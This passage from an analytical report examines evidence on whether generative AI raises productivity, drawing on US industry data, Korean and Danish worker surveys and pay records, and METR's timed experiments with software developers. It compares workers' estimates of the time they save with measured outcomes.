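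*Mind the Gap* repeats the exercise using the share of workers who use AI instead of the time they save. The St. Louis Fed's 2026 summary of the paper, also titled *Mind the Gap*, reports that US industries with 10 percentage points more AI users had 2.9 points more cumulative productivity growth from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2025. Time savings are again too small to explain this difference. US workers in the survey saved 2.3% of hours and 43% of them used AI, so 10 points more users should save about half a percent of hours, which is less than a fifth of the growth difference.

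The same problem appears when the economists compare the United States with Europe. Based on the industry pattern, they calculate that higher AI use could have given the US 3.2 points more productivity growth than Europe since 2022. Based on workers' reports of time saved, the US advantage over the six European countries is 0.5 to 1.3 points.

Bick and colleagues write that the industry estimates "are not causal". Industries that were already doing well may have had more money and more reason to buy AI. For instance, a software company whose sales rose after the pandemic would show both fast growth and heavy AI use even if its chatbots had no effect.

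They could partly test this idea for Europe. They compared 29 countries, removing differences that affect a whole country or a whole industry, and checked whether AI use in 2025 also predicted growth between 2015 and 2019. Generative AI was not yet in use then, so a link would mean that AI use was simply higher in industries that always grow fast. They found no clear relationship for those years. For 2019 to 2024, a 10-percentage-point higher share of firms using AI was associated with 2.4 to 5 percentage points more cumulative growth, but the result was no longer statistically significant when they left out utilities, where productivity swings widely.

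The test makes it less likely that lasting differences between industries explain the pattern. It can't rule out changes after 2019, such as the pandemic moving a lot of office work online. The industries that benefited from that shift are largely the ones that now use AI.

### Official productivity growth

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, shows that US productivity, or output per hour, in the nonfarm business sector rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The bureau's first estimate was 3.6%, and such a large revision is a good reason to look at longer periods. Productivity rose by 2.4% over the past year. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, which is faster than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

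Output per hour has grown an extra 0.8 points a year since 2019, making it about 5.5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. If workers had turned all the time they saved into more output, that would account for 2.2 points of the 5.5, or about 40%. This is an upper limit on what the reported hours could account for, and some of the extra growth came before workers had generative AI.

AI can explain even less of the growth in a single year. The 2.2% is the total saving compared with working without AI, which built up over several years, and only the increase during a year adds to that year's growth. Savings rose from 1.8% to 2.2% of hours between May 2025 and May 2026, which could have contributed at most about 0.4 percentage points to growth of around 2.4%.

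Fortune (2026) overlooks this difference when it calls the economists' estimate of a 1.1% gain by late 2024 modest next to productivity growth of 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024. The 1.1% covers both years together, when productivity rose by about 3.9%. If the estimate were right, AI would have caused more than a quarter of that growth, which is not modest. But the estimate comes from workers' reports and a model, and nobody has found that gain in the productivity data.

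Economists who start from the official data credit AI with less. Çakır Melek and Miller of the Kansas City Fed found that industries where more firms use AI had faster productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025. But an industry's contribution to national productivity growth also depends on its size, and AI use explained less than 3% of the differences in how much each industry's contribution had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing, for example, added more to the national improvement over that period than the information sector did, despite using less AI.

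They also found that the recent growth is concentrated. The industries that contributed least, which together make up 64% of the economy, added nothing on balance. Time savings are spread much more widely, which suggests that most of the growth so far has other causes. In July, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh told Congress that AI had made workers "a bit more productive", according to Fortune.

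### What the hours leave out

The FRED Blog calls the reported savings "inherently approximate". Some sources of error make the 2.2% too low. Bick and colleagues count savings of less than an hour as zero, and 22% of AI users in the seven-country survey gave that answer. If each of them saved half an hour a week, the average per user would rise by about seven minutes. People may also use AI without knowing it, for instance when a word processor suggests the end of a sentence.

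Estimates of hours saved also leave out improvements in quality. An analyst who uses AI to write a clearer report, but spends as long on it as before, would correctly answer that AI saved no time. Several experiments in *Mind the Gap* found that AI improved quality, but Bick and colleagues left this out of their comparison because they saw no obvious way to weigh it against speed.

New tasks could push the figure in the other direction, because people can report hours saved on work they wouldn't have done without AI. Suppose the analyst asks a chatbot to translate a long foreign report that might contain something useful. Translating it by hand would have taken days, so "more than 4 hours" is a truthful answer. But without AI the analyst wouldn't have translated it, and the translation may have been worth only a few minutes of work.

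Respondents also have no way to say that AI slowed them down. Someone who spent three hours correcting an AI draft they could have written themselves in two can only choose "less than 1 hour", which counts as zero. The average therefore leaves out any time lost. If 10% of users lost an hour a week, subtracting those losses would lower the average by six minutes a week, roughly cancelling the adjustment for small savings.

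The survey can overstate the time AI saves when one person uses it and another checks the output. An analyst may save two hours by sending a department head an AI draft, and the department head may then lose an hour finding its mistakes. The analyst reports two hours saved, but a department head who did not use AI that week is not asked the question, so the survey shows a gain of two hours when the firm gained one.

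Every answer depends on a worker's estimate of how long the week's work would have taken without AI. Someone who has used AI for a year may no longer remember how long it takes to write a summary without it, and may imagine starting from scratch instead of using the templates and shortcuts they had before. People may also remember how quickly the draft appeared and forget the time they spent rewording the request. Averaging thousands of answers cancels out these errors only if the overestimates and underestimates balance. Checking whether they do requires timing the same kind of work with and without AI.

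## What Korean workers do with the time AI saves

Saved time raises a country's productivity only if workers use it to produce more or employers pay for fewer hours. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Suh and Oh, economists at South Korea's central bank, asked Korean workers how AI had changed the time their tasks take and the amount they produce. The reported changes in time and output were almost unrelated, and Suh and Oh conclude that workers take most of the saved time as leisure on the job.

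### Three uses for half an hour

Suppose an insurance clerk processes 16 claims in an eight-hour day, and AI cuts the time to seven and a half hours. The clerk can process a 17th claim, rest for half an hour or go home early.

| What the clerk does | Claims | Recorded hours | Claims per recorded hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes another claim | 17 | 8 | 2.13 |
| Rests at work | 16 | 8 | 2.00 |
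| Leaves early, and the employer records it | 16 | 7.5 | 2.13 |
| Leaves early, but the employer still records a full day | 16 | 8 | 2.00 |

If the clerk rests, output per recorded hour doesn't change. Leaving early raises it only if the employer records the shorter day, which is unlikely for someone on a fixed salary. In all four cases, the clerk could still truthfully tell Gallup that AI improves their productivity.

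### How the survey measured time, output and leisure

Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 employed people aged 15 to 64 between 19 May and 17 June 2025, using a polling company's online panel. They recruited extra people from occupations with few workers, then weighted the answers to match the Korean workforce by occupation, age and gender.

Respondents reported their total weekly hours at work and how many of those hours they actively worked, excluding breaks and idle time. They then chose their main tasks from a list for their occupation and estimated how AI had changed the time each one took. Unlike respondents to the US survey by Bick and colleagues, they could answer that AI had slowed them down, and a few did.

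Respondents reported their current "individual output volume" relative to a pre-AI level of 100, so 120 would mean 20% more. Suh and Oh calculated leisure by subtracting active hours from total hours at work rather than asking about it directly.

They report that 51.8% of workers have used generative AI for work at least once, and 37.4% had done so in the week before the survey. Asia Business Daily's *51.8% of Korean Workers Have Used Generative AI for Work*, an article on the first results from August 2025, reports that 17.1% use it regularly for work.

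Among people who had used AI in the past week, working time fell by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The average across all workers, including non-users, was 1.4%. Kim's Herald Business article, *Bank of Korea report*, omits this distinction in its opening sentence and gives the 3.8% figure for South Korean workers as a whole.

Time savings also varied widely around the average. More than half of users saved no time, while a small group saved over 20%. A single task accounted for about 70% of the typical user's savings.

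### The evidence for leisure

The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. When Suh and Oh compared workers with similar jobs and backgrounds, an extra 1% of time saved was associated with no change in output, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3% to +0.3%. If workers had spent all the saved time on more of the same work, output should have risen by about 1%.

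Comparing individual tasks instead of workers again gave an estimate close to zero. But the interval ran from about −1.9% to +1.5%, so that comparison can't rule out that all the saved time became output.

Suh and Oh directly estimate that leisure's share of users' time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points. This is too small to support the claim that leisure absorbs most of the gain. If users had rested for all the time they saved, the share should have risen by at least three points, assuming they had been actively working for at least 80% of their day. The 1.3 points would fit the 1.4% saving for the whole workforce much better, but Suh and Oh report it for users. Since each person took the survey only once, the earlier level of leisure was presumably reconstructed from the savings people reported.

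Job satisfaction offers some indirect evidence that workers use the saved time to rest. Among users whose output had changed by the same amount, those who saved more time were more likely to say AI had made them more satisfied with their jobs. The link is modest, with the average time saving of 3.8% associated with an increase of about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to +5. Workers may enjoy the extra rest, or those who like AI may rate it generously on both time saved and satisfaction.

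### Why a correlation of zero doesn't settle it

The correlation between time saved and output can be zero even when output has grown. Suppose two clerks each process 16 claims in an eight-hour day, and AI speeds them up equally. One processes a 17th claim in the same eight hours, so reports no time saved and 6% more output. The other still processes 16 and rests, so reports 6% of time saved and no extra output. The clerk who reports saving more time produces less, yet together they process 33 claims instead of 32.

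Across a whole workforce, such differences in how people use the gain lower the correlation, while differences in how much AI helps them raise it, so the two effects can cancel out. The average change in output would be more informative, but Suh and Oh do not report it.

This objection depends on how people understood the question about time. If they took it to mean how long a fixed amount of work takes, the first clerk would also report a saving, and a correlation of zero would be better evidence that saved time doesn't become output. Suh and Oh describe the question both ways, as about the time a task requires and as about the change in weekly hours.

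The answers about output are also odd. Among users, 36.1% said they produced less than before they used AI, and 40.4% of these explained that they weren't used to it yet. Beginners may well lose some output, but it is hard to explain why so many people would when few said AI made their tasks take longer. Some may have misunderstood the question. Someone who lets AI write half of their letters might say that their "individual" output has fallen by half. More motivated workers also reported smaller output gains than others who had saved as much time, although they should be the least likely to spend that time resting.

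Workers may also overestimate the time they save. A clerk who believes the claims take seven and a half hours when they take almost eight has hardly any extra time to rest or produce more. Random errors in the estimates would also weaken the correlation. If three-quarters of the variation in reported savings were error, a true 1% rise in output for each 1% of time saved would look like a rise of about 0.25%, which is within the interval Suh and Oh found.

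Some Korean studies don't rely on workers' estimates of their own output. In a June follow-up, *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가?* ("Does AI adoption raise productivity?"), Suh, Oh and Yoon (2026) compared AI use with productivity growth across industries. The correlation has been −0.10 since late 2022, whereas in the United States productivity grew faster in industries that use AI more. In a preliminary study, *How many Years Does It Take for AI Adopting Firms to Realize*, Nam (2025) found that Korean firms using AI were more productive than others, but the difference was not significant after accounting for other firm characteristics. These results make a large hidden rise in output less likely. They don't show whether workers rest in the time they save or save less time than they think.

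### Who has a reason to produce more

The follow-up gives better evidence that incentives matter. For each 1% of time saved, the reported increase in output was one percentage point larger for self-employed people than for employees, 0.7 points larger for professionals than for office clerks, and 0.5 points larger for heavy AI users than for lighter users. A self-employed translator who finishes early can take another job and keep the fee, while a salaried one may only get more work for the same pay.

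The figures for these groups are differences from a comparison group, although news reports describe the groups as exceptions in which productivity rose. Members of the comparison group share a particular mix of age, job and industry. Among them, each 1% of time saved was associated with 0.8% less output, although the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Adding the self-employed advantage gives a gain of about 0.3% for each 1% of time saved. By this estimate, even self-employed people who otherwise match the comparison group turned less than a third of the saved time into output.

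Suh and colleagues suggest that employees with little to gain from extra effort may rest or stop at "good enough." They cite an experiment in which professional illustrators achieved higher quality per hour with generative AI, but many worked for less time, and some ended up with worse pictures. They also blame bottlenecks, such as the department head in the earlier example who approves only one report a week. An analyst waiting for that approval is idle, but not by choice, and subtracting active hours from total hours would count the wait as leisure.

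Suh and colleagues estimate that Korean productivity would have risen by 1.0% if workers had turned all the saved time into output. They call this an upper limit and treat it as a possible part of the economy's 3.9% growth between late 2022 and mid-2025. Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch* instead adds the 1.0% to the 3.9%, reporting that growth could have reached 4.9%. The 4.9% figure is correct only if none of the saved time has become output so far.

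### Would Americans do the same?

Korean employees may find it easier than Americans to rest in the time AI saves them. Korean law generally requires employers to have just cause for a dismissal, while most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, so an American who visibly has spare time takes a bigger risk. Koreans also work somewhat longer hours on average, which may make a break more attractive than another task.

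Denmark is a useful comparison because hiring and firing cost employers about as little there as in the United States. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations well suited to AI and asked chatbot users what they did with the time they saved (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026). Eighty-five percent said they spent it on other tasks, about 30% on more of the same task, and fewer than 10% on more breaks or leisure.

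This is nearly the opposite of the Korean conclusion, and the question was more direct. But some people will not want to admit, even in a confidential survey, that they rest during paid hours. The percentages are also shares of people rather than hours, and time spent on another task adds little if the task wasn't worth much.

American time diaries, in which people record how they spent a day, also show little sign of extra leisure. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer days and had less leisure, particularly after the release of ChatGPT. Those longer workdays could also have included more rest, and the data, which end in 2023, measure each occupation's exposure to AI, not whether a given person used it.

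### When employers expect more

Employers could fill the saved time with more work. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) asked public-sector workers whether this was happening. Among those who had used generative AI, 79% said it had improved their productivity and 29% said it had increased what was expected of them.

The March 2025 survey covered 3,362 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, South Africa and seven European Union countries. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and did not weight the answers, so the percentages describe these respondents better than they describe public-sector workers in general.

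The 29% also depends heavily on how many South Africans took part. More than half of South African users said expectations had risen, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the other regions. South Africans made up about three in ten users but, by these figures, more than half of those who reported higher expectations. For American public employees, "fewer than 20%" is a better figure than 29%.

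Many employers may not ask workers to do more because they don't know AI is saving them time. In the EU countries, 65% of respondents had used generative AI, but only 19% said their organization had adopted AI. Workers have a reason not to tell their managers, since they could lose the time they save. Even a manager who knows may not think 18 minutes a day is worth reorganizing for. Samil Oh told Asia Business Daily that the savings had been too small to change company policies, but that companies would have to decide how to use them if they reached five or ten hours a week.

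Expectations can also rise without a formal target. In an eight-month study of a 200-person American technology company, Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student, and Aruna Ranganathan found that employees with AI took on tasks that used to belong to others and sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, often without being asked. Ye warned in an interview with Counts, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley's business school, that such extra effort can gradually become what others expect. The study covered a single company in an industry enthusiastic about AI, but in the public-sector survey, nearly half of AI users in technology and digital services also reported higher expectations, compared with around 20% in other professions.

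In some jobs, higher targets would turn saved time into output. If the insurer asks for 17 claims a day and has enough claims waiting, the clerk's saved half hour raises output by 6%. If the clerk really saves only ten minutes, meeting the same target means skipping a break, rushing the checks or finishing at home. If the work at home isn't recorded, output per recorded hour would still rise by 6%, but output per hour actually worked would rise by much less.

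However, an insurer can't process more claims than its customers make. If 16 clerks each save half an hour a day, 15 of them can handle the work that used to take all 16. Asking each clerk to process more claims would raise productivity only if the insurer employed fewer clerks or cut their paid hours.

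## Danish workers' reports compared with their pay records

If AI helps people produce more per hour, some of them should eventually earn more or work shorter hours for the same pay. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for both effects by linking their survey of Danish workers to monthly government records. By December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, they detected no effect on pay or hours, even among people who said AI saved them more than an hour on the days they used it.

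### Linking answers to records

The Danish tax authorities record every employee's earnings, hours and occupation each month. Every Dane also has a digital mailbox, which the national statistics office used to invite 115,000 people in the 11 occupations to the late 2024 survey. The occupations include teachers, software developers, accountants and office clerks. The 25,000 people who completed the survey came from 7,000 workplaces, and the office could match nearly all of them to their records. A similar survey in late 2023 identified people who had started using chatbots early.

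Humlum and Vestergaard chose occupations where chatbots can save time on at least one common task. Their results therefore don't describe the whole Danish workforce, but any effect on pay should appear in these jobs first.

About 22% of the people invited completed the 2024 survey, so AI enthusiasts could be overrepresented. To check, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the lottery prize for taking part from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. The largest prize raised the response rate from 20% to 23%, but the share of respondents who used chatbots hardly changed. People who needed a bigger prize to take part were apparently about as likely to use chatbots as those who didn't, but the test can't cover the majority who ignored even the largest prize.

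### What chatbot users reported

About 60% of respondents had used a chatbot for work, and 16% used one daily. Among those who had used one, 76% said it saved them time, 53% said it improved the quality of their work and 48% said it made them more creative. Only 20% said it made them more satisfied with their job.

Users reported how often they used chatbots and roughly how many minutes they saved on those days. Someone who uses a chatbot one day a week and saves 37.5 minutes that day averages 7.5 minutes per working day, or 1.6% of an eight-hour day. The average for all users was 3.0%, about 14 minutes a day. American users reported saving about 5.5% of their hours, but that figure covers only people who had used AI in the past week, while the Danish one includes people who had used it just a few times.

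Employers' policies strongly affected whether workers used chatbots. Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one, compared with 93% where the employer encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and provided training. This fits Gallup's finding that employees with supportive managers use AI more often.

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed several people at most workplaces, so they could also test whether such links merely reflect one person's mood. When they replaced each worker's answer about employer encouragement with their colleagues' answers, encouragement predicted AI use even more strongly. However, the associated increase in the share of users who said AI saved them time fell from 10 percentage points to about 5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Encouragement probably gets more people to use AI, but the evidence that it makes AI more useful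 to each of them is weaker. The 5-point estimate could be too low, since encouragement brings in people who have less use for a chatbot.

### Difference-in-differences

Danish workers who use chatbots earn more than similar workers who don't, by about 9% if their employers encourage AI use and 4% otherwise. To find out whether AI caused the gap, Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's pay changed over the same period.

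Suppose these are two groups' average monthly earnings in kroner.

| | November 2022 | December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 42,000 | 44,100 | +5% |
| Non-users | 40,000 | 42,000 | +5% |

In December 2024, the users earned 5% more than the non-users, the same gap as before ChatGPT existed. Both groups' pay had grown by 5%, so the estimated effect of AI is zero. If the users' pay had grown by 7%, to 44,940 kroner, the estimate would be two percentage points.

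The method assumes that without AI, both groups' pay would have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe that, but the records show that before ChatGPT, future users' pay was already growing slightly faster. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also made estimates that subtract this earlier trend.

They then ran another check that does not depend on who chose to use AI. Workers whose employers encourage AI are 36 percentage points more likely to use it than similar workers elsewhere. If AI raised pay, these workers' pay should have risen relative to that of the others, regardless of individual ambition or talent, but it did not.

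### No detectable effect on pay or hours

The actual records resemble the example. The earnings gap between users and non-users existed before ChatGPT and did not widen afterwards. Hours worked, hourly wages and the chance of having a job did not change detectably either.

The data rule out an average effect on earnings above 2%, or above 3% without the adjustment for earlier trends. The 3% limit is safer because the adjustment can hide part of a gradual rise in users' pay after 2022 by treating it as the continuation of an older trend.

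Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects above 1%, using records that ended in June 2024. The estimates in the 2026 version are still centered on zero, so its higher limit does not mean that an effect has begun to appear. The newer version may be less precise because it compares users with a smaller group, non-users whose employers do not encourage AI.

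Humlum and Vestergaard also found no detectable effect on earnings among the workers most likely to have gained. These included daily users, people who had adopted ChatGPT by late 2023, and those who said it saved them more than an hour on days they used it. They also included workers who reported new tasks or better quality, and users whose employers encouraged use and provided both a company chatbot and training.

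Total hours, wages paid and hiring changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged AI than at others. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in several of the 11 occupations, but the decline was no steeper where employers encouraged AI.

### How large a gain the records could miss

If workers turned a 3% time saving into 3% more output and received all of the benefit in pay, their earnings would rise by about 3%. The Danish records are evidence against an effect that large. But workers rarely receive the full value of a productivity gain. The 2025 version cites research on Swedish workers that found pay rises by about 26% of a gain specific to one worker and 10% of a gain shared across a firm.

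At those rates, a 3% rise in productivity would increase pay by only 0.8% or 0.3%, both well below what the study can detect. The pay records therefore cannot show whether the average user's productivity rose by 3% or not at all.

The absence of a detectable effect among people who report large time savings is harder to reconcile with their reports. Someone who saves 90 minutes every day saves about 19% of an eight-hour day, and at the higher Swedish rate that person's pay would rise by about 5%. But the group includes people who save that much time only on the few days they use AI, and estimates for small groups are less precise.

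When asked directly, 98% of users said AI had not affected their earnings. In the 2025 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard compared these answers with reported time savings and estimated that only 3% to 7% of the saved time translated into higher earnings. Both the earnings effects and the time savings are self-reported, and the pay records are not precise enough to confirm the estimate.

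The answers about pay show that users don't credit AI with every possible benefit. They are much weaker evidence about whether users estimate their time savings correctly, because time saved is harder to check than pay.

### Why pay may not follow productivity

In a summary of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard warn that surveys alone "may overstate AI's reach" and that pay and employment records alone miss changes inside workplaces. Productivity could rise in several ways without affecting those records.

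Employers may keep the gain. In a competitive job market, workers whose own skill with AI makes them more productive could ask for a raise or take that skill to another employer. But an employer who doesn't know about the gain has no reason to offer more, and one who paid for the chatbot and the training may feel entitled to the benefit. The best test would be to check whether sales or profits rose at firms that adopted AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard could not do this because their data on firms' finances end in 2022. Executives in other countries mostly report no effect on sales per employee, which makes a large hidden gain less likely.

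Wages also adjust slowly. Most workers in the study negotiate pay once a year, so about two rounds had taken place since ChatGPT appeared. Some also have little room to negotiate because unions and employers set their pay centrally. This is true of nearly all teachers covered by collective agreements, but of no software developers.

| Occupation | Users who say AI saves them time | Share of work hours saved | Covered workers with centrally set pay |
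|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing professionals | 90% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Software developers | 84% | 5.6% | 0% |
| IT support specialists | 76% | 3.5% | 12% |
| Office clerks | 69% | 2.2% | 35% |
| Accountants | 71% | 1.6% | 9% |
| Teachers | 64% | 0.7% | 96% |
| All 11 occupations | 76% | 3.0% | 19% |

If rigid pay systems kept productivity gains from showing up in pay, marketers and developers who used AI should have seen their pay rise relative to non-users in the same occupation, while teachers should not. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect in any occupation. This is only weak evidence against rigid pay as the whole explanation, because the estimates for single occupations in the 2025 version generally ruled out only effects above 6%, about the share of working time that marketers and developers said they saved.

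The records of hours are even less informative about short-term changes, because they would rarely show a salaried employee leaving early. The survey did not ask how many hours people actually worked.

The question about the use of saved time was hypothetical. The 85% who chose other tasks said what they "expect" to do if a chatbot saves time, which is better evidence of their intentions than of how they used any time they saved.

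Another possibility is that workers accept the same pay because AI makes their jobs more pleasant. The survey offers limited support for this, since only one in five users reported higher job satisfaction.

### New tasks

Some of the saved time may go into work that AI creates. About 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted AI reported entirely new tasks, compared with about 8% of those whose employers did not. Users who reported saving more time were more likely to report new tasks.

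Humlum and Vestergaard asked these workers to describe the tasks in their own words, then sorted the answers. About 42% of the AI-related tasks involved producing something, such as drafts, ideas or data analysis. Another 35% involved checking AI's output or making sure people used it properly, and 26% involved fitting AI into existing work, for instance by writing a policy on its use.

Whether such tasks raise productivity depends on what they are worth. A marketer who uses AI to analyze customer data that nobody had time to study before may bring in more sales. A teacher who checks homework for AI writing is doing work that was unnecessary before students had chatbots. About 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, so AI can create work for people who get none of the time savings.

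Setting up AI could also raise productivity later. An IT specialist who spends a month connecting a chatbot to a company's files produces little during that month but may save colleagues time for years. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then rises. The Danish answers fit this pattern, but they can't show that productivity will rise later.

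New tasks are unlikely to explain most of the missing pay effect, since more than four in five users reported none. How researchers look for new tasks may also affect how many they find. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, found that early generative AI use had no detectable average effect on whether workers reported that technology had created or displaced tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard asked specifically about chatbots in occupations suited to them, so they were more likely to detect small changes.

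### Users changed occupation more often

One outcome in the records did change. By December 2024, chatbot users had increased the time they worked in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job compared with non-users, equivalent to an extra four users in every 100 moving into a new occupation full-time. Users most often moved into IT support and office work, where newcomers don't need a license and can often choose their own tools.

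AI may have helped these people do jobs they lacked the experience for, or they may have changed jobs for other reasons and then found a chatbot useful while learning the work. The timing fits either explanation, because users and non-users had changed occupation at similar rates before ChatGPT.

Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for AI users who switched occupations than for other Danish workers. But those other workers include everyone who stayed in the same occupation, and people often switch to get better pay. Comparing users who switched with non-users who switched would better show AI's contribution.

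### Evidence since 2024

The Danish records end before the AI agents of 2026, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the 2024 survey, about 80% of chatbot users used ChatGPT, and most did not use any chatbot daily. The study is therefore good evidence about the first two years of workplace chatbots, but weak evidence about the tools Gallup's respondents used.

Use has grown quickly since then. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports on a European Central Bank survey of 11 euro area countries, which do not include Denmark. The share of workers using AI on the job rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, and the median user reported saving three hours a week. That is 7.5% of a 40-hour week, compared with the Danish average of 3%, although the two surveys measured savings differently.

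Research on European firms gives more positive results than the Danish study. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimate that adopting AI raises labor productivity by 4% without reducing employment. They attribute the increase to capital deepening, meaning each worker has more equipment, software or other capital to work with. The gains are concentrated in medium and large firms. Employees of adopting firms also earn more, but the Danish records show that such a gap may have existed before the firms adopted AI.

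*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked 21,559 US firms' spending on AI to records of their workforces. After adoption, employment rose by about 10% at the firms that spent most heavily on AI, and entry-level employment rose by 12%. Employment did not change significantly at firms that spent little. Heavy spending may matter more than the encouragement and training that Humlum and Vestergaard studied, but firms that are already expanding also have more money for AI. A larger workforce is also not necessarily more productive, because if a firm's staff and sales both grow by 10%, its sales per employee stay the same.

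## Software developers' estimates compared with measured times

Testing whether workers misjudge how much time AI saves them requires timing similar work with and without AI, then asking the workers what difference they think it made. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, did this with software developers in early 2025. The developers believed AI had shortened their tasks by about 20%, but the tasks on which they could use it took 19% longer.

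AI has improved a lot since then, and METR now thinks it probably speeds developers up. The experiment is still useful evidence about people's estimates, because very few studies have both timed workers and asked them about the same work.

### How METR timed developers in early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code is public and open to outside contributions. The developers had worked on their project for five years on average, and the projects contained more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

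Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task, which allowed it on 136 tasks and ruled it out on 110. Because developers described each task before the coin flip, they couldn't save the easy ones for AI, or split one AI-assisted task into three and appear to get more done. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models of the time.

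The developers logged their own time on each task, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens so the researchers could check how they worked. The measured times are therefore also a kind of self-report, but noting how long a task just took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken without AI, as Gallup's question requires.

Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average. These tasks were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' earlier predictions, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). If a task took 100 minutes without AI, a similar one took about 119 minutes with it. The developers had expected it to take about 76 minutes, and afterwards they thought it had taken about 80.

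The developers could largely tell long tasks from short ones, as their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. AI's effect is harder to judge because nobody does the same task twice. Each developer completed about 15 tasks, lasting from minutes to hours, and a 19% difference between two small sets of such tasks is easy to miss.

The work may also have felt easier with AI, and people may mistake less effort for less time, though the experiment did not test this. Some developers said AI made the work less tiring. The screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible.

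In a later study, *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), developers who rated their own performance higher did perform better, both with and without AI. This is consistent with METR's result, because a developer can correctly tell a good session from a bad one and still be wrong about whether AI helps on average.

Becker and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to how well the developers knew their projects. AI could add little to what they knew, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and often had to clean up the rest. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could save a lot of time.

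### The second experiment and its missing tasks

METR (2026) published results from a second experiment in February. It began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first.

| | Early 2025 | From August 2025, returning developers | From August 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
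| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

The best estimate for both groups is now a time saving, but both confidence intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI helped. METR still believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these estimates, because the developers and tasks that AI helps most were the most likely to be missing from the data.

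Some developers refused to take part in METR's study because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand.

A few such tasks can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI halves the total, from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the experiment because they might have to do it without AI, the measured saving is only 5%.

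The lower pay probably made this worse, since $50 an hour gave developers less reason than $150 to work without AI. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the longest ones, working without AI would look faster than it really was. Others had trouble logging their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

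These problems make a larger gain likely, but its size is unclear. METR notes that they seem to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the distortion. The argument also depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI helps with most. They misjudged its average effect in the first experiment, although someone who expects AI to cut a task from 20 hours to two is probably right that it saves time.

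METR is redesigning its experiment and is considering a shorter version with higher pay. Its existing results predate most of the models released in 2026, so they can't show how much time current AI agents save.

### Speed and value

Even accurate timing wouldn't show how much more a worker contributes, because AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes), each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

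There are two ways to calculate the engineer's gain in speed:

- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33% (8 ÷ 6).
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50% (12 ÷ 8).

The gain in value should lie between the results of the two calculations. The first leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The second counts every additional pull request as worth the hour it used to take, although the engineer didn't think it worth an hour before. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, one of the simple formulas economists use, it rises by 41%.

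The range widens when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the same method gives gains of 67% and 200% in speed and 124% in value. These calculations assume that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose accordingly. METR acknowledges that they may not, in which case the gain in value could fall outside the range.

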